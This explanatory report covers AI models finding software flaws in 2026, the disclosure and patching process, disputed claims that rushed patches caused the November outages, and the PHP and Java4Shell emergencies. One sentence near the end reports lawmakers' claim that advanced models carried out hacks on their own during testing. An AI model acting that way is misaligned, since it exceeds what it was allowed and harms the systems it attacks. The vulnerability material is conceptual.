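# AI-found software vulnerabilities and the strain of fixing them in November 2026

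## How a software flaw is found, reported and fixed

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that someone could use to break in, steal data or stop the program working. Software makers fix flaws by releasing patches, which are changes to the program's code. In 2026 AI models began to find flaws much faster than people had. In November, outages struck Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency (NSA) and Apple within about a week. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) described the outages as a hint that the rush to patch was breaking things. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reported that some patches for AI-found flaws were causing system failures.

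That account combines three claims: that AI has greatly increased the number of known flaws, that the people and processes that fix flaws are overloaded, and that hurried fixes caused the outages. Each claim concerns a different stage in the life of a flaw, and any of them could be true without the others.

### One flaw, from discovery to deployment

In this invented example, one volunteer, the maintainer, looks after a small open-source library (code that anyone may read and build into their own programs) that unpacks compressed documents. Each compressed file begins with a number that gives the length of the unpacked document. The library sets aside that much memory and writes the document there without checking that the number is correct. An attacker who sends a file with a number that is too low can make the library write past the end of that memory and, with some skill, make the machine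 run the attacker's commands. A software company sells a document system that includes the library, and a bank uses that system to take in loan applications.

First, someone has to notice the missing check. This could be a security researcher, a member of the company's staff, a criminal or an AI model. For most of the history of software, finding flaws was limited by skill. The AI company Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that many flaws went unnoticed for years because few people had the expertise to find them. Automated testing can miss flaws too. The usual tools feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs and wait for a crash, but they can run a faulty line many times without trying the combination of values that triggers the fault. In FFmpeg, a widely used program for encoding and decoding video, such tools ran one faulty line five million times and missed the flaw.

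Next the finder has to confirm the suspicion by building a file with a false number and showing that it makes the library overwrite its memory. The finder also judges severity, partly by whether a stranger on the internet can reach the faulty code or only someone who has already logged in. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses "candidate" for every distinct crash or hypothesis that Anthropic's models produce, and "true positive" for a finding that an outside security firm has confirmed, including duplicates and flaws that nobody intends to fix. Confirmation takes skilled people hours, and a finder who skips it leaves that work to the maintainer.

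The finder then tells the maker privately and allows time for a patch before publishing anything, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote guidance for makers, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), with the NSA and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. It suggests replying within two or three business days and keeping a channel for reports separate from customer support, where staff might overlook a report or leak it. The maker's staff then triage the reports, deciding which are real and which flaws to fix first.

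By convention, a flaw is usually kept secret for 90 days. A longer period is not obviously safer because, as CISA points out, attackers may find the same flaw independently, and secrets shared among many parties tend to get out. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the deadline for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027 to 30 days for the two most serious grades and 45 for the rest, with a target of seven days where attackers are already using the flaw. The policy also commits Anthropic to seek agreement on a sustainable pace before it sends one project a large number of reports. The shorter deadlines partly undermine this commitment, since a volunteer with a day job and forty reports gains little from an agreed pace if there is less time to fix each flaw.

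At some point the flaw gets a CVE number, its entry in the international public list of known vulnerabilities. Several kinds of organisation may assign numbers, and the software's maker is often one of them. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the organisation whose remit fits best gets the first chance to assign, and must publish the record within 72 hours of making the number public. A patch need not wait for any of this. The rules matter more for what a count of CVEs means:

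- The library and the document system share the faulty code, so they share one number, however many other products contain it.
- Two flaws that programmers could fix independently should get two numbers.
- An organisation that cannot decide whether something is a vulnerability should lean towards assigning a number.
- A flaw in software that was never publicly available, such as the bank's in-house programs, should get none.

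A CVE total therefore leaves out an unknown amount of repair work inside large organisations and does not show how many machines each flaw exposes.

Meanwhile the maintainer writes the patch, in this case a line or two that compares the stated length with the actual data and rejects the file if they disagree. Most of the work is making sure that the check closes every route to the fault and breaks nothing else. CISA advises makers to look for the same kind of mistake elsewhere in their code and to let the finder test the fix. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that serious flaws found by the company's model took an average of two weeks to patch. In the invented case, the software company must then add the corrected library, test its own product and release its own update before the bank can do anything.

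The last step is deployment, in which each organisation that uses the product installs the patch on its own machines. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US standards institute NIST, sets out the work. The bank's staff must first know that they have the library, which is hard when it is built into another product. They then rank the patch against others, schedule it, check that the file is genuine, try it on test machines, install it, confirm that it has taken effect and keep watching in case someone undoes it. The bank is limited by its staff and by the outage window, the few hours when it can have the system down. Sometimes other software has to change first, and in heavily regulated fields the manufacturer may make customers wait for testing and certification. If the maker has stopped supporting a product, it will not release a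 patch.

### Why the release of a patch starts a clock

Before the patch comes out, perhaps a dozen people know about the missing check. Afterwards, anyone can compare the old code with the new and find the added line that checks a length. A competent reader concludes that the old version did not check it and that a false length will do damage. If the software is open-source, anyone can read the change directly. With commercial software, the attacker has to work from the finished program, which is slower but possible.

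So the bank is in more danger once the patch is released, until its staff install it. Souppaya and Scarfone write that risk usually rises once a flaw is public, because attackers are then more likely to develop exploits, or working methods of attack. Some makers release a patch without saying what it fixes. CISA advises against these "silent fixes" because far fewer users install an unexplained change, and attackers can still find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions. A common compromise is to announce the flaw but hold back the details. Anthropic, for example, generally waits 30 days after a patch before it publishes a full technical account.

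That compromise works only if turning a patch into an exploit takes a while. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*, Hido Cohen of the security firm Dream described an attacker who built a working exploit nine hours after the disclosure of a critical flaw and aimed it at government customers. Cohen added that most organisations could not even convene the meeting to approve a patch in that time. This is a single case, reported by a firm that sells protection. Google likewise told the House Homeland Security Committee in written testimony (2026) that attackers were using AI to exploit newly disclosed flaws before defenders could apply the patches, though it gave no comparable timing.

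### Why a patch can break a working system

Suppose the bank installs the patch in a hurry. Its branches have fifteen-year-old scanners that have always written a slightly wrong length at the start of each file. The old library didn't check the length strictly, so it accepted the files. The patched library rejects them, and loan applications stop. Engineers call this a regression, something that worked before a patch and fails after it. The patch is correct, but the bank had been depending on the old library's loose check without knowing it.

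Other failures occur because programs depend on one another. The new document system may need a newer database, which the bank's accounting program cannot read. Installation can also change settings as a side effect, and Souppaya and Scarfone note that this sometimes creates a new security hole as the update fixes the old one.

Many patches take effect only when someone restarts the program or the whole machine. A server that has run for a year may behave differently after a restart if an administrator changed a setting by hand and never saved it. And if a thousand machines restart in the same hour, they all contact the login server at once, which puts more load on it than it handles on an ordinary day.

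Testing catches only some of these problems because a test system is usually a smaller, tidier copy of the real one, with new scanners, few users and no end-of-month rush. When a patch fails in live use, staff can remove it, go back to the earlier version or restore the machine from a backup. Each of these brings back the original flaw, which is public by then. Security staff who want to install patches early have therefore long argued with business managers who want to test them longer.

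Souppaya and Scarfone mostly side with the security staff, arguing that an organization can largely control the disruption from patching but has little control over the disruption from a break-in. This is persuasive for a bank that installs one patch on a quiet Sunday, but less so for one that installs sixty in a week, because its staff may be unable to tell which patch caused a failure and should be removed.

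### What AI changed in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and a programme, Project Glasswing, that would give selected organisations the model to search for flaws before attackers had anything similar. Eleven launch partners joined, among them Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. (Three of those partners later had outages in November. This fits the story about patching but proves little, since they also run some of the largest computer systems in the world.)

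The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all without human steering. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system designed with a focus on security, that would have let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control. In the invented case, such a model would have read the library, identified a possible missing check and built the false file to prove it. The first step and much of the second would have needed almost no human labour.

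The later steps still needed people, and the strain showed within weeks. In May Anthropic wrote that progress, once limited by how fast people could find flaws, was now limited by how fast they could verify, disclose and patch them. Firms with their own programmers coped best. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, compared with 22 using an earlier Claude model, according to Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*.

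April 2026 is best read as a sharp step in a trend already under way, and Anthropic was not the only company involved. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) announced a policy for reporting flaws in other people's software ten months before Glasswing, and its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) lists AI-powered analysis among its methods. By spring 2026 software makers were using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as well as Mythos Preview to find flaws in their products, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reported. Google has a tool, CodeMender, that looks for flaws and drafts fixes, and specialist firms such as XBOW run AI security-testing platforms. Anthropic later widened access to its models. In August it added the successor to Mythos Preview to its code-scanning product, as *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of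 Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes, and in October it opened its strongest models to security teams that apply and qualify.

### What "overwhelmed" can mean

Reports about the November outages often described somebody or something as overwhelmed, and the word covers at least three situations.

The volunteer who maintains the library can receive more reports than they can read. By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they badly lacked capacity, and some had asked it to slow down. On 2 November, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) showed 5,087 flaws disclosed to open-source projects and 629 that the company knew had been patched.

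The bank can have too many patches to install. In May Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told organisations to prepare for such a "patch wave". Microsoft fixed 622 flaws on July's Patch Tuesday, the day each month when it releases security patches. Hendrix and Faler say this was a record. Helping the volunteer maintainer finish more patches makes the bank's problem worse, because each patch is one more for the software's users to test.

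Finally, the changes can make the bank's computers fail, as when a thousand machines restart together and overload the login server. Officials seemed to mean something like this in November. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a congressional official's remark that organisations were pushing through more patches at once "than the system was designed for". "The system" might mean the servers or the routine by which staff approve and install patches.

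The ambiguity matters because the evidence is different in each case. Unanswered reports show that maintainers are behind, and uninstalled patches show that organisations are. Neither shows that a patch brought down a server. A bank can go a month without trouble while thousands of patches wait to be installed, or lose a day to one bad patch when it has no backlog. To attribute an outage to patching, investigators have to link a particular change to a particular failure.

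## What officials and executives said in November 2026

Most people who heard that hurried patches had caused the outages got the claim, directly or indirectly, from one newspaper article. On the evening of Tuesday 17 November 2026, Jeff Stein reported in The Washington Sun that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that the week's outages came from attempts to fix AI-found flaws. He cited three unnamed people familiar with those conversations, who said the fixes had temporarily overwhelmed the systems.

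### From the server room to the newspaper

Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) reprinted passages in which the only unnamed person Stein quoted was a congressional official "briefed on the matter". The official spoke of too many patches at once and said that the flaws AI was finding made patching more urgent. The quoted remarks don't link any particular patch to any particular outage. The claim that patches caused outages is Stein's summary of what the sources said the executives had said.

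When a bank's system fails, an engineer who can compare the time of the failure with the log of recent changes is best placed to know why. The engineer tells a manager, who tells an executive, who tells a member of Congress. Someone who was in the room, or heard about it afterwards, then tells a reporter. Each of them has reason to shorten the story, so "we were in the middle of a big patching push when it happened" can easily become "the patches caused it".

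JPMorgan Chase had its trouble on the Monday and the NSA on the Tuesday, so the explanations had also reached Congress, and then a journalist, within about a day. Early explanations of outages often change. Microsoft first attributed its failure of 11 November to a server upgrade and later traced it to a hidden defect in a network fix from the summer (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Associated Press).

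Stein wrote broadly of "this week's widespread tech outages", and *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the Microsoft, aviation, Chase, NSA and Apple failures together under the same explanation. Bank executives and the NSA can speak about their own systems, but they are not obvious authorities on why Microsoft's email stopped or why the aviation regulator grounded flights. Even if Stein's sources relayed everything accurately, their testimony is evidence about little beyond the banks and the NSA.

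Other outlets soon stated the claim more firmly than Stein had, although Stanciuc told readers that The Next Web had not verified it. Tangermann wrote in the headline that the banks and the NSA "admit" AI caused the outages, though the banks had publicly blamed only software bugs. Ibbetson (2026), in *Inside the secret briefings*, told Daily Mail readers that they would learn what "really crashed" the systems. All three writers relied on the Sun's reporting for what the executives had told Congress, so their articles did not independently confirm it.

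The Sun's headline used the ambiguous phrase "AI-driven patches", and a Slashdot commenter suspected that the real trouble was patches written by AI. Stein's text, however, is about flaws that AI found, regardless of who wrote the fixes.

### Who supported the explanation by name

About two hours before the Sun published, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had offered much the same explanation on the record in the *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Network Outages* (2026). Warner said that AI was exposing flaws across large numbers of systems at unprecedented speed, and that companies and agencies felt pressure to install fixes quickly and sometimes simultaneously. He said this could strain systems not designed for such rapid change. He called the assessment preliminary and said that investigators still had to determine what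 had caused the incidents. According to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026), he named no affected system, gave no technical findings and established no common cause.

Warner's spokesperson went further, telling Forlini that the botched installation of patches was linked to the NSA outage and to "the banking outages". This is the most specific on-the-record support for the Sun's account, which also covers the banks and the NSA. Forlini noted that Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase had all suffered outages that week, but the spokesperson's quoted words do not name any of them.

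The timing shows that Warner was not repeating the newspaper, but he and Stein's three sources may all have been passing on the same few conversations. The NSA briefs people in Warner's post, and Stein's sources were people familiar with briefings to members of Congress. No public evidence shows whether Warner's account is independent, so I would give the two accounts together only a little more weight than one.

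Nikesh Arora, chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, wrote on X that some of the outages were "a consequence of a deluge of patches", but did not say which ones. His company sells security products, so he gains when customers believe they cannot cope alone, though he is also likely to hear from them when patching goes wrong.

The specialists Forlini interviewed explained how such failures could happen but did not claim to know that any particular one had. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, said that an AI tool can find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else the fix will break, and that the person who approves the patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. Jeff Collins, chief executive of the IT company WanAware, said that discovery now runs at machine speed while testing and deployment still run at human speed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity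 Alliance said that staff sometimes lack time to test every update fully because attackers can exploit known flaws.

They described the problem differently. Shah called it a failure of implementation. Steinhauer saw a necessary phase, like closing a cracked bridge for repairs, and hoped that discoveries would peak and then decline as companies fixed the underlying faults. Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode, whom Stein quoted, did not expect a decline soon, because more advanced models would keep finding more flaws. An organisation can get through the period with temporary staff and some difficult weeks if Steinhauer is right, but it needs a permanently different way of installing patches if Calvin is.

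The evidence that banks were under pressure is stronger than the evidence that the pressure caused any failures. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting to make sure they were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). CNBC reported that by October Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Mythos had exposed. Robert McMillan of The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft's October update contained about 1,400 fixes, up from about 170 a year earlier. He also found that most of the operators blamed upgrades that had gone wrong, which is equally consistent with the patching explanation and with ordinary bad upgrades.

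### Who denied a common cause

Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he saw no evidence of a link between the incidents and "no reason to believe at all" that there was one, as quoted by Ibbetson. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication of a link or of malicious actors, Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported. Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Marriott also said they had no evidence of a connection or a cyberattack. *Top Dem senator says AI is contributing to outages* (Hagstrom, 2026) presented Rubio's and Warner's views as conflicting, though they may not conflict.

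Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin gave a third account. He told CNBC on 17 November that organisations were pushing new technology on top of "really old computer systems", that this seemed to overwhelm the systems, and that more such failures would follow. He said he was 98 percent certain that this was not a cyberattack. His quoted remarks do not mention patches or AI-found flaws, though Tangermann treated them as agreeing with the Sun's sources, and both accounts involve overwhelmed systems. "New technology" could mean a security patch, a new payments product or a replacement for an old network, and only the first would support the patching explanation.

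Raj Rajarajan, a cybersecurity professor at City St George's, University of London, gave the Associated Press another possible explanation for the outages. He said much of today's infrastructure was not designed for the computing demands of large AI services. On that view, AI strains old systems through heavy use, whether or not they are being patched. People who agreed that "AI was behind the outages" could therefore mean different things, and slower patching would help only with outages caused by patches.

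### Why most of these statements can be true together

Suppose pipes burst in five houses on one street on the night of winter's first hard frost. Nobody sabotaged them, and no burst caused another. A plumber could truthfully say that the bursts were unconnected and also that they all happened that night because it was cold.

The outages may have happened because several organisations, hurrying to deal with AI-found flaws, each separately broke their own systems. That would be consistent with "no cyberattack", which rules out a saboteur, and with "not linked", which in its narrow sense rules out one failure spreading to the next or a single fault causing them all. Warner blamed the pressure to patch in the same statement in which he denied any attack or coordinated effort. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton also saw no signs of a coordinated attack and attributed the NSA's outage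 to patching.

If Rubio used "linked" in a broad sense and meant that nothing at all connected the failures, not even a shared rush to patch, he was contradicting Warner's explanation. The public was worried about hackers at the time, so the narrow sense is more natural, but his words allow either.

The patching explanation could still be false even though the statements are compatible. Large organisations change their software all the time, and some of those changes, including routine upgrades unrelated to security, fail in any month. The explanation holds for a given outage only if the operator was installing a security patch, AI contributed to the patch or its urgency, and a normal period of testing, which the operator skipped or shortened, would probably have caught the fault.

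The denials did not cover every incident that month. A person familiar with the matter told the Associated Press that attackers had breached an unclassified CIA system that handles open-source intelligence. The breach was separate from the outages Rubio was discussing, so it doesn't contradict him, but it is a reason not to apply "no cyberattack" to other incidents.

### Testing the fact-check

The day after the Sun's article, Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) rated as "misleading" the claim that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress that AI-driven patches overwhelmed systems and caused the outages. It rated two implied claims "unproven": that AI-accelerated patching of old systems was a new systemic risk behind the whole wave of outages, and that officials were more candid with Congress in private than in public. Crosscheck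 wrote that official explanations from the aviation regulator, JPMorgan and the NSA "contradict" the Sun's account.

The NSA's and JPMorgan's explanations are less specific than the one Stein reported, but compatible with it. The NSA cited "scheduled routine maintenance", which normally includes installing patches. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, which could include a regression introduced by a patch. Stein's sources were describing what banks and the NSA had said, so the aviation regulator's explanation matters only if they also meant to include that outage.

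The "misleading" verdict also mixes two questions: whether the executives told Congress this, and whether it was true. JPMorgan's public statement addresses why its systems failed, but it isn't evidence of what an executive said in a private meeting. In the NSA's case, Clayton's public remark directly supports the Sun's account. He gave the same explanation on television, which also weakens the idea that officials were confiding a secret to Congress.

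Crosscheck had a stronger case for "unproven". The Sun's wording suggested that one new kind of risk explained the whole wave, which nobody had shown. If the banks made a private admission while publicly citing a "software bug", they were less candid in public than in private, but the only evidence of that admission comes from unnamed sources.

Testimony of this kind can establish that a conversation probably took place and roughly what people said in it. Having three sources makes it less likely that one of them misheard or invented it, but adds much less evidence that the executives were right, because all three could be repeating the same mistaken briefing. An executive who tells a lawmaker that the bank broke its own systems is admitting a failure, which makes the claim more believable. But executives may also have a motive to say "we were protecting customers from AI hackers", because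 it is more flattering than "we tested an update badly". Matching accounts given separately by the banks and the NSA would be stronger evidence than any number of people describing one meeting, though each could speak only for its own outage.

In their updated article of 25 November, Grantham-Philips and colleagues still described problems that "appeared to emerge from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions". Companies other than Microsoft added nothing to their public explanations when the Associated Press contacted them.

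### How Congress responded

Some lawmakers had acted before the Sun's article could have influenced them much. On 17 November Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton to urge a national effort against AI-enabled cyber threats (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). The senators argued that AI can find flaws and help attackers use them faster than many organisations can respond. They added that testing and installing patches across connected systems can take weeks or months and may disrupt essential services. This warning is general and is not evidence that patching caused any particular outage.

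Mullin, Clayton and the FBI's deputy director also appeared at a House hearing. In *'What the hell is going on?'*, an article on the outages, Geller (2026) wrote that businesses would struggle to upgrade ageing systems as AI kept finding serious flaws. Much like Mullin, he stressed that the age of the systems mattered as well as the number of patches.

Proposals for legislation followed within days. On 18 November, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported on a bill to set up a board that would review cyber and AI incidents. Lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the federal government's AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology providers. Stanciuc, writing the same day, described a new House bill, possibly the same one, as a response to the speed of AI bug-hunting. If a review board had the power to obtain the operators'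 change logs, it could check what the anonymous sources could not: which patch, if any, came before each failure, and how long staff had tested it.

Warner, who was about to become chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wanted a law requiring companies to disclose AI vulnerabilities, according to Walsh (2026) in *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are…*. On the same day, 19 November, he said there was "no evidence this is an AI-generated attack" and called for federal regulation, according to Thompson (2026) in *Warner on recent tech outages*. If the law required companies to publish AI-found flaws quickly, their customers would have to patch even faster, and Warner blamed the outages on that pressure. Letting companies report flaws privately to a government agency, with time to prepare a patch, would avoid much of that pressure.

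On 2 December, Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats planned to investigate AI companies and push for new rules because of a different danger: advanced models had carried out hacks on their own during testing. Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws.

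## The urgent PHP and Java fixes of October and November

Most of the world's websites run on the programming language PHP, and four weeks before the Sun's article they all needed an emergency patch for it on the same day. On 17 November, the day the article appeared, Oracle released an urgent patch for Java, a language large companies use for much of their software. Researchers at the security firm Calif had used AI to find both flaws.

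### How an old suspicion about PHP became an emergency

When someone opens a web page, a server running PHP typically assembles the content and sends it to the browser. PHP is free, open-source software maintained by volunteers and by developers paid by the non-profit PHP Foundation. It runs WordPress, which powers about 43 percent of all websites. *Government websites in Europe and elsewhere go dark* (CNBC, 2026) reports that PHP runs roughly 75 percent of the websites whose programming language can be identified, while *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) puts its share at nearly 70 percent of all websites.

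The patch fixed two flaws in how PHP handles memory and errors. Either could let an attacker without a password run commands on a web server. Both scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026).

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes how a PHP developer found the first signs of one of the flaws two years earlier, while fixing a problem that an outside audit had found in 2024. The security team suspected that an attacker could use the flaw but found no way to do so. The team drafted several fixes, but each would break older programs, create a new way to crash a server or force changes on many third-party extensions. The team worked by consensus and could not agree, so work stalled and restarted for months. Fear of regressions thus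 helped to delay the fix, and the Foundation called the delay a "structural failure".

In July 2026 OpenAI invited Calif to join Patch the Planet, a programme that gives open-source projects access to its restricted security models. Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* (2026) says its researchers did not expect to find anything critical, because other firms and labs had already audited PHP extensively with AI. The PHP Foundation had also arranged a scan with Claude Mythos earlier in the year. But Calif's Stefan Esser had found a related memory flaw in PHP in 2004, and the team asked questions based on that work. Calif dates its discovery to 1 August, two days after the audit began. The team used GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*.

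AI therefore found at least one of the two flaws only in a loose sense. A person had already seen the fault, and a person's memory of a 22-year-old bug guided the search. AI's contribution was to prove that the fault was dangerous. The security firm Wiz, which found both flaws independently, wrote that exploiting them took a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve", as quoted by Krebs. Open-source projects have many old reports of bugs that nobody has managed to exploit, and some of those bugs could become emergencies in the same way.

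### How the secret got out

Calif reported the flaw to PHP on 11 August, and OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day. Wiz reported it on 24 August, and OpenAI sent more ways to exploit it on 18 September. The PHP Foundation made the fix its security staff's top priority from the first report, and they eventually worked around the clock and through weekends.

The participants planned to publish the patch and the flaws together on Thursday 22 October. Krazit (2026) explained in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that they wanted no gap because current AI models can produce an exploit quickly. Software distributors received the patch in advance, and companies such as Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, helped prepare protections.

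The plan failed two days before the agreed date, when the flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC on Tuesday 20 October. Calif also mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, and copies spread after the firm deleted it, as Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. According to the Foundation, the software distributor Chainguard broke the agreement early on Wednesday by publishing packages that contained the fix, so attackers could study it while almost everyone else waited. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's questions about this.

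PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day, to about 13:45 UTC on Wednesday. They said they could not have released it sooner because they were still packaging the fix. So for nearly 23 hours, anyone could know that most websites had a critical flaw, but their owners had no official patch to install.

### Why sites went offline

During those hours an operator could filter suspicious traffic or disconnect the site. Cloudflare switched on filtering rules at 03:02 UTC on Wednesday, but its technology chief, Dane Knecht, called them a stopgap. Government agencies in the Netherlands and Finland, among others, disconnected sites before the fix came out, amid reports that hackers were already breaking in. The Dutch cybersecurity agency took down its website. Xinhua's *Critical PHP flaws prompt shutdowns of government websites across Europe* (2026) reports that Finland also suspended online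 government services and that Oxford City Council in Britain closed its site as a precaution. Greig counted hundreds of sites offline that day.

Cybersecurity agencies in Europe, Australia, Japan and Britain told PHP users to update immediately or go offline until they could. NSA (2026) similarly advised listing every system that relies on PHP, patching it, replacing versions too old to patch, and disconnecting anything that cannot be updated at once.

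Operators chose these closures because of AI-found flaws, not because a patch had gone wrong. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, likewise took supporting services offline until it could patch them safely, and warned that its wikis might also go down. Krebs predicted error pages across the web as sites updated. An official later tied the NSA's November outage to PHP patching, four weeks after the agency had urged everyone to patch at once.

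It is unclear whether the operators were right to disconnect, because the evidence about attacks is mixed. Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patch, according to *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026). That was three days before the CVE numbers spread, so either news of the flaw had leaked earlier or someone else had found it. But CISA had seen no exploitation when it issued its alert on 21 October, according to *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (gHale, 2026). Two large security firms, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, announced successful attacks and then withdrew the claims.

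On 26 October CISA added both flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities and gave civilian federal agencies until the 29th to patch them. On 27 October Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*, reported thousands of failed attempts and no confirmed success, and cited a spokesperson who pointed out that the list covers failed attempts as well as successful ones. The same day, Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, reported that some attacks had succeeded. By 4 November the headline of Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described the exploit as "ravaging" servers, though that word doesn't measure the damage.

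So the mass break-ins that many people feared came slowly, if at all. The shutdowns were still defensible. On the morning of 21 October, operators knew that there was a working exploit and no official patch, but they could not know how hard the exploit would be to copy. Taking a council website offline for a day does little harm compared with a takeover of the server. The harm was greater in Finland, where residents lost access to public services.

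### How far the PHP patch got

InfoQ reported that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right package and how to tell whether it had installed. WordPress normally updates itself, but PHP is separate software on the server, and Wordfence, which makes a security add-on for WordPress, warned that automatic updates would not apply the fix. The owner of a bakery with a WordPress site may never have heard of PHP and may not know whether the web designer or the hosting company maintains it.

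The monitoring firm Censys counted 42 million PHP services reachable from the internet. By 27 October, more than 10 million of them had installed the patch, about a quarter in six days. That is fast for so many separate owners, though much of it may be due to hosting companies that update thousands of sites together.

The rest will go more slowly, and some will never finish. PHP's developers fixed only versions 8.2 and later, because they no longer support older ones, while the flaws go back to version 5.4. An owner on an old version has to move to a newer one first, which can break the site's own code. Cisco's research group Talos estimated that roughly half of vulnerable systems might never get a patch. An analysis by VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 used unsupported versions and only 85,000 had the newest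 release available before the emergency. (One address can host many services, which may be why this total is so much smaller than Censys's.)

Those who installed the October release soon had to patch again. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that someone disclosed another critical PHP flaw two days after that release, with a fix not due until the November update. On 19 November PHP patched seven critical flaws, one of which existed because the October fix was incomplete, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). Haste does not seem to explain the gap, since the October fix took ten weeks of full-time work and had several outside firms to check it. The Foundation had said from the start that faults in such a central part of PHP were hard to fix cleanly.

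### Java and the copies nobody can see

The flaw was in the Java runtime, the software that runs Java programs. It could let an attacker without a password crash the runtime or take control of the server. Calif's researchers used AI to find it, according to *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026), and Oracle credited two of them, Quang Luong and Albert Yang. The researchers named it Java4Shell after Log4Shell, a notorious 2021 flaw in a widely used Java component.

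News of the Java flaw also got out slightly early. On 17 November, The Hacker News' *Oracle to Patch 11 Java Flaws Today* (2026) described an unconfirmed report of a critical Java flaw, ahead of Oracle's scheduled update that day. Oracle's patch fixed the flaw within hours, so there was no long wait like the one in October. In an alert that evening, CISA told organisations to patch immediately, starting with internet-facing systems, and to search their inventories for copies of Java inside other companies' products (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug*).

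Those copies are slow to fix. Several organisations besides Oracle publish their own versions of the Java runtime. CERT-SE's *Kritisk sårbarhet i Oracle Java* (2026), an alert from Sweden's national incident-response team, lists seven that have the same flaw, including those of Amazon, Microsoft, Red Hat and SAP, and warns that products with Java built in may also be affected. Makers often put a private copy of the runtime inside their product so that it works the same on every customer's machine.

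Suppose the bank from the earlier example runs forty products that each contain a private copy of Java. Its staff can install Oracle's patch on their servers in an evening, but the forty private copies will still have the flaw. Those copies may not appear in the bank's inventory, because they came inside products such as a payroll system or a building-access system. Replacing a private copy by hand may break the product or end the maker's support for it. So the bank has to wait for forty makers to release updates, though one of them may no longer exist, and then test and schedule each update.

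Microsoft's outage on 11 November and JPMorgan Chase's on the 16th both came before Oracle's patch was public. The rush to fix Java4Shell therefore cannot explain either one, unless the companies had advance copies of the patch, as some distributors did with PHP.

### What the two cases do to a count

| | PHP | Java |
|---|---|---|
| First signs | 2024, during work on an audit | Missing |
| Discovery with AI | 1 August 2026 | Missing |
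| Private report | 11 August (Calif, OpenAI); 24 August (Wiz) | Missing |
| First public word | 20 October | By 17 November |
| Patch | 21 October | 17 November |
| CISA alert | 21 October | 17 November |
| First known attacks | Attempt on 17 October; success disputed on 27 October | Missing |
| Share patched | About a quarter by 27 October; later figures missing | Missing |

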